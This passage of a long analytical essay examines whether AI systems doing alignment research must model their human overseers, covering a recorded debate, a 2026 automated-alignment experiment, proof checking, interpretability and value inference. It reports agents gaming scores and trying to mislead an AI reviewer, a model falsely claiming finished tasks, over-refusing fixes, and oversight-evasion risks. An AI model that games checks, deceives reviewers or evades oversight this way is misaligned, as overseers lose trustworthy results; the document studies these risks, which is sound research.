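Automated alignment research makes the problem harder because, as Yudkowsky pointed out to Patel, its claims about superintelligence have no test like the furnace. Reviewers would have to judge the reasoning, and the more carefully they did so, the more the AI could learn about how they judge, which is a form of the grading route.

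IDA may leak less information about people than the conversation suggests. Garrabrant suspected that neither speaker had given IDA its strongest defense. In Bensinger's transcript, he says that IDA as intended should work almost as well on physics problems if well-meaning aliens replaced the people. The feedback would then consist mostly of good ways to break up a problem and would reveal little about human psychology. He thought this might be possible if the people followed strict enough procedures.

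### Science without people

Garrabrant asked whether an AI could do superhuman work in science and engineering without learning from people. Shah said it almost certainly could, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he would have bet against training an AI this way to reason well about science in general. It would have to use a process like evolution to discover how to reason, and learning from people would be much easier. AlphaFold handles one well-defined problem whose answers experiments can check, so it shows that a narrow scientific tool can work without a human model. It doesn't settle whether an AI that reasons about science in general could.

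Garrabrant agreed that an evolution-like search is dangerous too, because a system that isn't taught how to reason may reason in ways nobody understands. A system that has learned from people may reason in more familiar ways, but its overseers can no longer keep it safe by forbidding it to think about them. He considered these risks different in kind, and by the end he wouldn't say which was worse. He wasn't satisfied with either approach, so he argued that researchers should explore both.

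Shah thought an AI limited to science would be the safer choice if it were only somewhat smarter than people, because it would lack the model of its developers that it would need to act against them successfully. He was much more afraid of this approach for systems far beyond human ability. Such a system might have goals that more resources would help it achieve, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then act against them. With an approach like IDA, developers could at least hope they had trained the system to try to help. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on the restriction forever. People would eventually have to get human values into the future, and he accepted that his approach postponed this.

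An audience member asked whether an AI under Garrabrant's restriction could think about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. AI safety seems to require thinking about agents, and an AI that understood agents in general might attack whoever was running its sandbox without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant found thinking about agents frightening, though less so than thinking about people, and worried that any very powerful system would need to do it. Shah said that anyone who adopted the restriction should probably forbid thinking about agents as well. The restriction would then exclude some purely mathematical alignment research along with research on human values. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, said that an AI unable to interact with people seemed unable to help solve all of alignment, and asked for a plausible story of how it could help. Garrabrant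 had suggested using it to develop brain scanning, but said he couldn't give a good story in terms of existing physics.

### What each conceded

Shah said that at the start of the conversation he had not appreciated how much information about people process-level feedback requires, and that his original claim had been too strong. He was now "a little bit more interested" in systems without human models, because this feedback might introduce unnecessary risks, but he still wouldn't have put resources into them. Garrabrant said his views had changed little during the conversation. They had changed more before it, when his focus shifted from the dangers in the 2019 essay to the difficulty of telling honest from manipulative thinking.

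Shah and Garrabrant disagreed less than they had expected about systems without human models. Shah was only slightly more pessimistic than Garrabrant about whether anyone could build one for science, whether it would be enough to save the world, and whether it would be safer. Both thought the whole plan was unlikely to work. Shah also favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, though he saw this as mostly separate from technical research.

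They disagreed about the alternative. Shah thought an approach like IDA was more than 100 times as likely to work, because he expected oversight to be good enough to keep a system that learned about people from manipulating them. Garrabrant had no plan he thought likely to succeed, so he found an approach whose risks nobody had studied more attractive than one whose risks he believed he understood. Tyre offered to let them debate whether Shah's optimism about oversight was justified, but Garrabrant wanted to hear from the audience first, and they never returned to the question.

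## What automated alignment experiments required the AI to know about people

Shah and Garrabrant thought an AI would learn less about its graders if they judged only its results, not its reasoning. In 2021 no AI could do enough alignment research to test this. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that came close to grading by results alone. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train bad behavior out of language models, and automatic tests determined which ways worked. The experiment makes it possible to check the second premise, that doing alignment research well requires a model of humans, against research that AI systems did.

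### Ten failures and a score

Each team of five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one alignment failure in one small, openly available language model.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool output |
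| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
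| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring rule. They measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result each method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

On one hallucination benchmark the original model scored 0.577, so a method that raised the score to about 0.79 would close half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%.

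An agent could try almost any training method that took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. It could fine-tune the model on examples, train it to prefer some answers to others, or adjust its internal activations directly. It could also fill in templates, use public datasets and collect answers from the model it was fixing. It couldn't use benchmark questions or copy the behavior of a stronger model, including the agent itself. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked each proposal against these rules. The agents shared a literature review and a leaderboard, and worked for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

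On all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on an additional benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for more testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat the original model in almost every run of Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke the bad behavior and an AI judge rates the worst response.

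Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. This check was loose because the test was too small to catch a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse on all ten failures, by up to 12 points.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours per idea. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic summarized the deception result as the agents closing 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, though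 an appendix to the paper gives 82% for the agents' best method.

The agents mostly ran ideas, checked the scores and tried again, which the researchers could not do. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better. They take the result as support for a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

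The result doesn't suggest that the agents understood people better than the researchers did. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The agents, unlike the researchers, had many chances to improve on that idea. Chen and colleagues also found no clear difference between 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction.

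### What the agents had to know about people

Reducing hallucination comes closest to requiring no information beyond the score. The model must answer from a passage without adding anything, and the passage either supports a claim or doesn't. An agent could make some progress by trying methods and keeping whatever raised the score. But the agents' instructions also said that the model shouldn't abandon a correct answer when someone presses it, so the task still involves a little human behavior.

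For deception, the agents needed general facts about people. In its write-up, the agent behind the best method described a model that knows the capital of Australia is Canberra but changes its answer when a user offers a $200 tip for hearing what they want to hear, or plants the claim that the capital is Sydney. The agent trained the model to repeat its own unpressured answer and to correct the planted claim. Training only on false claims might teach the model to contradict everything, so the agent paired them with true claims in identical wording. The researcher behind the best human idea listed the kinds of pressure to train against, including incentives, claims that everyone agrees, and emotional appeals. Anyone could find such a list in a textbook on persuasion, and it doesn't help predict what a particular overseer will miss.

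Privacy requires more knowledge of what people want. A doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, and the diagnosis alone doesn't explain why. The benchmarks test such norms, and the hidden benchmark tests the European Union's data protection law. An agent that writes its own training examples for privacy failures has to know the norms or find a dataset whose makers did. Knowing these norms fits the definition of a human model, but not of an overseer model.

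None of the three tasks required an agent to predict an overseer's judgment, but a few agents tried to predict a reviewer's. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved proposals. Some attempts involved more than one of these. One agent reasoned that it could imitate a sycophancy benchmark and defend the imitation "as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the phrasing enough.

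That reviewer was a copy of Claude, so the agent was predicting an AI's judgment rather than a person's. But a proposal had to convince the reviewer before any test could score it, and a human reviewer would have given the agent the same reason to attempt a trick. No attempt to trick the reviewer reached the top three on the leaderboard.

The experiment can't show that an AI ignorant of people would have done as well, because Claude already knew a lot about them. The agents also relied on earlier research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach. In a separate test without internet access, a literature review raised the share of the gap closed from 20.7% to 29.4%, although each figure comes from a single run.

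Two similar experiments from earlier in 2026 also relied on scores. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reported an agent that lowered measured rates of sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with very little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise an AI more capable than they are. The agents could therefore study supervision without modeling any human supervisor, though someone else had to ask whether people make the same kinds of mistakes as a small language model.

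### Where the score came from

The agents did not have to decide what people want from a language model, because the people who designed the score had already decided most of it. Chen and colleagues picked the ten failures and defined each as a specific behavior. For every candidate benchmark, they read about 25 questions and 25 responses to check that the answer key was right and that the model was showing the failure rather than misunderstanding the test. Each agent's instructions also included a line on what would improve each benchmark score. Some benchmarks used a language model to judge free-form answers, and such a judge needs its own model of people to recognize, for example, harmful help.

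In a version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the other version, they wrote that benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance decide this, "rather than open-ended human judgment". The second wording is more accurate because fallible people did judge what counts as a fix, but they finished before the search began, and the agents had no chance to influence them.

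The runs in which Chen and colleagues gave the agents less to work with show how much these people contributed. One team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a related one, and it made the model worse on another (−11.9%). In similar runs on jailbreaks, some of the methods that scored well made the model refuse nearly everything. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the rules required at least 58%. People know without being told that an assistant should answer harmless questions. The benchmarks didn't measure whether the model did, so Chen and colleagues had to add a separate check.

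That check mattered again when 12 agents spent a week working on all ten failures in a broader set, using a larger model. Their highest-scoring submission scored 48 on the combined scale but refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

Even a score that combines several benchmarks may reflect what people want only up to a point. Petri's judge rated methods for deception on a 10-point scale, where lower is safer. It gave 8.1 to a method near the bottom of the leaderboard, 5.4 to one near the middle, and 5.7 to the winner. Improvements beyond the middle of the leaderboard apparently raised the benchmark scores without making the model any more honest in conversation, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures and regard the question as open.

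The second premise therefore needs a qualification. This research did require a model of what people want, but the people who designed the tests could supply much of it, and the AI needed to supply only what the tests left out. That division of work depends on people continuing to design the tests. In a trial on a more advanced system, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The score in that trial came from Petri, in which an AI invented the scenarios and judged the answers using written instructions and scoring guides.

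Chen and colleagues also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation. To do this, an AI would have to work out what people object to in the examples and which other behavior they would object to for the same reason. People made that judgment in the August experiment.

### Research without a score

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sorts research into three kinds by how people can check it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement improved, as in the August experiment. In "normal science", they rely on experiments, mathematics or both. Much current alignment research is of this kind, including the finding that training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. In "conceptual research", people can only think and argue. His examples outside AI are philosophy, predicting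 the distant future and some political debate, where he thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of reaching agreement. His examples within alignment include threat models, overall safety strategies and criticism of methods that nobody can test yet.

This division depends on how research is checked, not on its subject. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because experiments and mathematics could test it. His list of conceptual alignment research includes work on reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet. That subject has nothing to do with human psychology, and people are involved only as judges of the work. Privacy violations are about people, but benchmarks can score them. The parts of alignment research that require knowledge of people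 because of their subject can therefore differ from the parts that require it because people grade the work.

Carlsmith agrees that alignment research exposes AI systems to more dangerous topics, including human psychology, than narrower sciences do, and he counts this as a reason to automate the narrower sciences instead. But he expects the most capable AI systems to have encountered these topics in training anyway, and he thinks the added risk is worth taking.

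Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that human approval, when it is the only check, proves little about work on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear standard of success, and people judge them wrongly in systematic ways. One example is deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about an AI that nobody has yet deployed. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is also fuzzy, but people can easily judge the answer.

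Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, assume that the AI researchers are not scheming, meaning they have no hidden objective. They start by arguing that training on human feedback leaves in place the errors reviewers miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. This can happen even if the AI starts with no model of its reviewers and doesn't want to fool anyone. In physics, later experiments expose such errors, as Michelson and Morley's did in 1887 for the theory that an ether carries light. In alignment, an error may not be exposed until a dangerous system is released.

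Correct findings can also lead to a wrong conclusion when they are combined. Suppose three tests each miss a scheming AI 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in one case out of 1,000, but if they share a flawed assumption, all three may miss it in one case out of 10. Reviewers who correctly approved every study but wrongly assumed the errors were independent could underestimate the chance of missing a scheming AI by a factor of 100.

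To avoid some errors, an AI must understand other AIs rather than people. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that names a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. To avoid the mistake, an AI would have to predict how another AI would interpret the file name, and knowing its overseers well would not help.

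The evidence for undetected errors is necessarily indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite proofs that were convincing but false, and report that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. People caught all of these errors, so the examples show that AI systems produce work that looks better than it is, but not how much of it gets past review. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research also contains undetected errors, but argue that the AI's will be harder to find.

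An expert's rejection can be better evidence than an expert's approval. Suppose AI agents worked on the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors rejected the result. The rejection would be fairly good evidence of a defect, since the authors would know the question well and the agents would not have trained on their opinions of earlier attempts. It wouldn't show whether the agents lacked scientific judgment or only a sense of what these authors look for. If developers then trained the agents on such verdicts until the authors approved, the approval would be weaker evidence than the earlier rejection.

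### Training for truth-seeking

If approval is unreliable, an AI trained on it may learn to repeat its graders' opinions. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, thinks developers could avoid this by having graders reward how an AI investigates, including whether it changes its mind on good evidence and identifies what is uncertain. The graders would use questions they have no settled view on, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrollment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. Several AI systems trained in slightly different ways would then research an important question, debate it and give a joint answer. To test the method, developers could leave everything after 2020 out of the training data and see whether the systems rediscover later findings.

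This might well reduce the copying of opinions, because graders can't reward agreement with a view they don't hold. But they still have views on what careful reasoning looks like, and grading the investigation is process-level feedback, which Shah conceded contains a lot of information about people. Clymer admits that some bias would remain. For example, a conservative who doesn't care about the minimum wage may still favor answers that keep government small. He is aiming for a reasoner that reaches better conclusions than people would, not a perfect one.

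As a baseline, he suggests training AI systems to predict what the most reasonable people of every political outlook would do, then letting those systems research and debate for a long time. No single group's opinions would dominate. But the systems would contain detailed models of particular people, and those would be models of overseers if the same people later checked the research.

Clymer considers misalignment the main weakness of his plan. An AI whose goal is human approval would appear to seek the truth in training, but would stop doing so once the truth no longer won approval. He says developers must be able to rule this out before they trust the results.

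A commenter pointed out that an AI that can tell original research from work people know how to evaluate could choose to behave well only on the latter. Preventing it from telling them apart would require severely limiting its knowledge, which the commenter thought would plausibly cripple it for many kinds of research. For alignment research, the limits would have to cover the field's literature, since papers such as the one by Bowkis and colleagues describe which tasks reviewers judge badly.

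## Proofs and the study of network internals

Reviewers' blind spots would matter much less if an AI could do alignment research that needed neither human judges nor knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant thought in 2019 that some work of this kind already existed. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists the following:

- safely interruptible agents, which learn in a way that gives them no reason to resist interruption
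- impact measures, which penalize an AI for side effects on its surroundings
- systems with clear formal specifications, including some "tool" AIs that carry out a set task
- some "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions
- containment, which limits what an AI can affect outside its sandbox

They added that some of these approaches still make most sense where someone is modeling people anyway. An impact measure is useful mainly for an AI that acts directly in the world, and such an AI will probably need to model the people around it. A robot that cleans an office has to predict where people will walk. Its designers must also decide which side effects count, since emptying a bin and breaking a vase both change the office.

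A method that normally involves human modeling can sometimes work without it. Kumar and Garrabrant describe debate as having human modeling built in, but they note that some technical results from such methods might carry over if an algorithm replaced the person. For example, if two AI systems argue about what a program will print, running the program settles it. Whether a method needs a human model therefore depends on what the AI has to produce and on who or what checks it.

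Mathematical proof and interpretability look like the best candidates for alignment research that an AI could do without modeling its human overseers. A program can check a proof, and interpretability studies the numbers inside a neural network rather than people.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematics. A theorem in Lean is a precise statement, and its proof is a piece of code. A small program called the kernel checks the proof step by step against fixed logical rules and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The kernel doesn't process comments, so a comment assuring the reader that a step is obvious makes no difference. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), a person, an automatic procedure or an AI can search for the proof, since the kernel checks every proof in the same way.

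An AI could train against the kernel for years without learning anything about people from its verdicts. This almost rules out the grading route, except that the kernel might have a bug. While working to verify a checker for Lean, Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, found a soundness bug, since fixed, of the kind that can let a false theorem through. According to Lean (2026), several groups have written independent kernels, so a disagreement between two of them exposes errors in either. An AI could exploit a kernel bug without knowing what any reader finds convincing.

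Machine-checked proof now extends beyond small examples. In February 2026, a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input, as Lean's chief architect de Moura reported in *Lean* (2026). It helps that people can state much of what they want from a compression library without referring to any person, such as that decompressing a compressed file should return the original.

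A proof about a neural network usually gives limits on its output. Suppose a tiny network in a car takes two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, and outputs 2*a* − *b*, or zero if that is negative. The car brakes when the output is at least 0.5. If *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. The car therefore brakes for every reading in those ranges, including the infinitely many that nobody tested. For larger networks, software computes such ranges layer by layer.

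A proof about a network may not hold for the network that actually runs. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) explain in *TorchLean* that developers usually train a network in one program, export it to another format and verify the exported copy, which may behave differently. Verification also often assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. If a car brakes only when the network's output is at least 0.5, rounding could turn 0.5 into 0.4999999, and the brakes would stay off. George and colleagues use a single definition of the network in Lean to both run and verify it, but the proof doesn't cover the code that runs on graphics processors. An AI doesn't need to know anything about people to find or fix any of these errors.

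### Someone has to state the theorem

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement is the one people meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus. A continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, reaches a maximum. A faithful Lean version states that if the set isn't empty, it contains a point *x* where the function is at least as large as at every point *y* in the set. Without that condition, the theorem is false. Another version states only that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as large as at *y*. This is trivially true, because *x* can equal *y*, and it doesn't imply that the function has a maximum.

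According to *The Faithfulness Gap*, current systems for translating ordinary mathematics into Lean accept all three versions. An AI would fail to prove the false one, which might alert someone to the mistake. The trivial one is more dangerous because the AI would prove it at once and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. The same reversal can ruin a safety claim. "One off switch works in every emergency" is a useful guarantee, but "In every emergency, something would switch the system off" might be true only because of switches nobody knows about.

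Machine checking therefore means that people don't have to judge the proof, but they still have to judge the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, as Miranda (2026) argues in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*. In Carlsmith's terms, proving a given theorem is normal science, while deciding which theorem would show that an AI is safe can be conceptual research.

If an AI writes the definitions and people approve them, human grading can again lead the AI to model its overseers. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of Lean specifications for programs, warns that subtle errors can survive direct human evaluation. Some specifications had missing parentheses that changed their meaning, and others were based on a misreading of the task. An AI trained on reviewers' approval could learn to pair a flawless proof with a definition that reviewers tend to misread.

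### Proving that a system is safe for people

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

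Some useful specifications hardly involve people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. For an AI that gives advice, though, the natural specification is that the advice never harms anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is a vague concept with disputed cases, and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. Developers could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler stand-in for harm could fail once a capable system optimizes for it, as in other cases of Goodhart's law.

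Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a definition of harm could refer to how a group of wise people would hypothetically judge an outcome. The theorem would then include a model of human judgment, and an AI would have to work with a prediction of the group's verdicts to prove anything about the system. That prediction would be close to an overseer model if the imagined group resembled the people who approve the system. Developers could also have a system infer the specification from human behavior, which requires a model of humans.

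Dalrymple and colleagues expect that in many cases the world model will also have to cover human behavior. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to specify a set of things a person might do and prove that the system is safe whichever one the person does. If a pedestrian is 2 meters from a car's path and can run at 4 meters per second, the proof must allow for a collision half a second from now, whether or not the pedestrian is likely to run.

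Proving that a system is safe whatever people do avoids the need for a human model, but it makes the system cautious. A car that allowed for everything pedestrians could do might never get down a busy street. The method also works poorly when safety depends on someone's judgment. If the possible behaviors include a reviewer who approves every plan, nobody can prove that review will stop a bad plan. Excluding that reviewer requires a claim about how real reviewers behave.

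A guarantee is also only as reliable as the world model behind it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a property proved within the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in 1,000 over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

They would leave much of the proving to an AI whose only contact is with a theorem prover. It would train on mathematics and computer science, learn to communicate with people only about formal statements and theories, and have no significant knowledge of the world outside those fields. This closely resembles Leike's theorem-proving engine. Computer science includes research on how programmers make mistakes, so the training material might still reveal something about people, but only general facts. *TorchLean* alone cites several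 studies of bugs in deep learning software.

Dalrymple set up a research program along these lines, called Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he wrote that general AI systems had advanced so quickly that it made more sense to build better mathematical tools for them than to invest in specialized systems. Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, set out its new plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She reports that £18 million meant for training AI models has gone to the tools instead. The original plan also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable "gatekeepers". Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before, and the program's applications now start with cybersecurity.

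Cybersecurity suits the method because many security properties, such as who can read a file, can be specified without defining harm. But Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the proofs, and she wants tools that help people articulate goals they can't fully put into words. The program is also seeking ways to combine the preferences of groups that disagree about acceptable risk. An AI that helped with either task would need to model humans, even if the AI that wrote the proofs did not.

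### Explaining what a network has learned

Interpretability has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so the role of people depends on how researchers score an explanation. Many researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks down another network's internal activity into features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how AI systems explain these features. One language model reads text that activates a feature and describes what the feature detects. Another model uses the description to make predictions, and the accuracy of those predictions becomes the score. OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023, and a system from the research group EleutherAI cut the cost by a factor of about 150 the following year.

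AI agents can now coordinate much of this work. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), one agent directs a second that extracts features and a third that explains them.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives an example of such a score. In one test, Google's Gemini Flash received a description of a feature and some text, and predicted from 0 to 10 how strongly each token (a word or piece of a word) would activate the feature. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they are unrelated.

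Suppose the description is "capital cities" and the text is "The train from Paris to Lyon". The model predicts 10 for Paris and 0 for everything else, but the feature responds to French cities, with a strength of 8 for both Paris and Lyon. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the responses, about 0.63, and it is calculated without anyone saying whether the explanation makes sense to them. If the description were changed to "French cities", the model would predict 10 for both and the score would rise to 1.

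According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers first used a related test, simulatability, to measure how accurately a person could predict a model's outputs from explanations of it. The paper replaces the person with a second AI and scores explanations by how much they improve its accuracy, so an increase from 70% to 78% scores 8 points. This substitution relies on evidence that such scores correlate with people's ratings of how useful the explanations are. That correlation might not hold if the AI can follow explanations too complicated for people.

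These are prediction tests, so flattering a reader doesn't raise the score. They are consistent with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that researchers can define how well an explanation fits a network. But a high score doesn't prove that an explanation is good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines shortcuts in the data that researchers use for scoring.

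Learning about people from the subject matter is harder to avoid when studying network internals, because a network trained on human text has presumably learned concepts about people. An AI that doesn't know what flattery is might describe a flattery feature as a list of adjectives, and then predict the feature's activity badly when someone flatters a person without using any of them. This work usually requires knowledge of people in general, but safety audits could require knowledge of particular overseers. For example, an AI auditor might examine a model that has learned which errors in safety reports a certain team overlooks. If the auditor can explain this feature well enough to predict which errors the team will miss, it has also learned a model of those overseers.

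### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is working on ways to explain networks in a formal language. The explanations described in ARC's *Competing with sampling* may be as long as the network itself and as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use them to estimate how often a model produces a catastrophic output.

The usual way to estimate the probability of an event is to run the model on many random inputs, which is impractical for very rare events. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is one in 10^18, so random testing would need roughly 10^18 runs to detect the catastrophe. An algorithm that used the conditions' independence could estimate each probability separately and multiply the results,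 which would take about 3 million runs.

ARC has made this work for very simple networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of testing on random inputs with less than a hundredth of the computation. This result doesn't depend on any reader's opinion, and an AI could improve such an algorithm without knowing anything about people.

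But these networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing about people or anything else. Trained networks remain an open problem. A full explanation of a language model would presumably have to include whatever the model has learned about people, even if nobody could read the explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He adds that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and that ARC is hiring someone to lead that effort.

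ARC's plan also needs a "catastrophe detector" to decide which outputs are catastrophic. One suggestion is to use a group of AI systems that investigate a model's outputs for anything suspicious, though ARC acknowledges that a smarter model could fool them. Like a specification of harm, the detector has to include a judgment about what people would consider catastrophic. The estimation algorithm can work without a model of humans only because the detector supplies that judgment.

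The same division runs through the rest of this research.

| Subarea | What the AI must know about people | Who or what checks the output | Where a human model enters anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptible agents | Nothing, for the mathematics | Proofs and simulations | Agents that work among people may predict who will interrupt them |
| Impact measures | Little, if designers choose which effects count | Simulated tests | Deciding which side effects matter, and acting in the real world |
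| Containment | Nothing, for the software barriers | Proofs and attempted escapes | Operators who read the AI's answers and might let it out |
| Proving a given theorem | Nothing | A proof checker | Perhaps in the literature used for training |
| Stating a safety theorem | What people count as harm, and how they may behave | People | In the definitions and the world model |
| Describing features in words | The human concepts that the network has learned | An AI's predictions, compared with actual activations | In features about people, and in making descriptions useful to readers |
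| Estimating rare outputs from a network's structure | Nothing, for networks with random weights | Comparison with random testing | In the catastrophe detector, and in explanations of trained networks |

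## Research on human values and human judgment

A theorem prover doesn't need a model of people because someone else decides what counts as harm. Some alignment researchers try to make that decision themselves, by working out what people want or by making human judgments more reliable. If alignment research requires a model of humans, or even of overseers, that should be clearest in this work.

### Inferring values from behavior

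An AI could try to learn what people want by watching what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function from observed behavior. The function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Developers often prefer this to having an AI copy the behavior, because an AI that has inferred the goal can pursue it in new surroundings and more effectively than the person did.

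The algorithm needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. Many researchers assume noisy rationality, meaning that people mostly choose well and rarely make serious mistakes. But human errors are often systematic. For example, if a man puts off the dentist every week for a year because he procrastinates, an algorithm that treats errors as random noise may infer that he doesn't care about his teeth.

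Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behavior reveals without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and bad habits. The person's policy, π, gives their action in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if *p*(*R*) = π. They suppose the AI knows π completely, so it can predict everything the person will do.

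Suppose Maria chooses cake over salad at every lunch. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | Cake 1, salad 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Cake |
| She always chooses wrongly | Cake 0, salad 1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Salad |
| She has a fixed habit | Cake 0, salad 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Either |

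All three predict cake tomorrow, so watching more lunches won't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior when given that reward function, even if only by ignoring the rewards. An AI that knows only the behavior therefore can't rule out any reward function. Whatever policy it chooses, it could fall short of the best result by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

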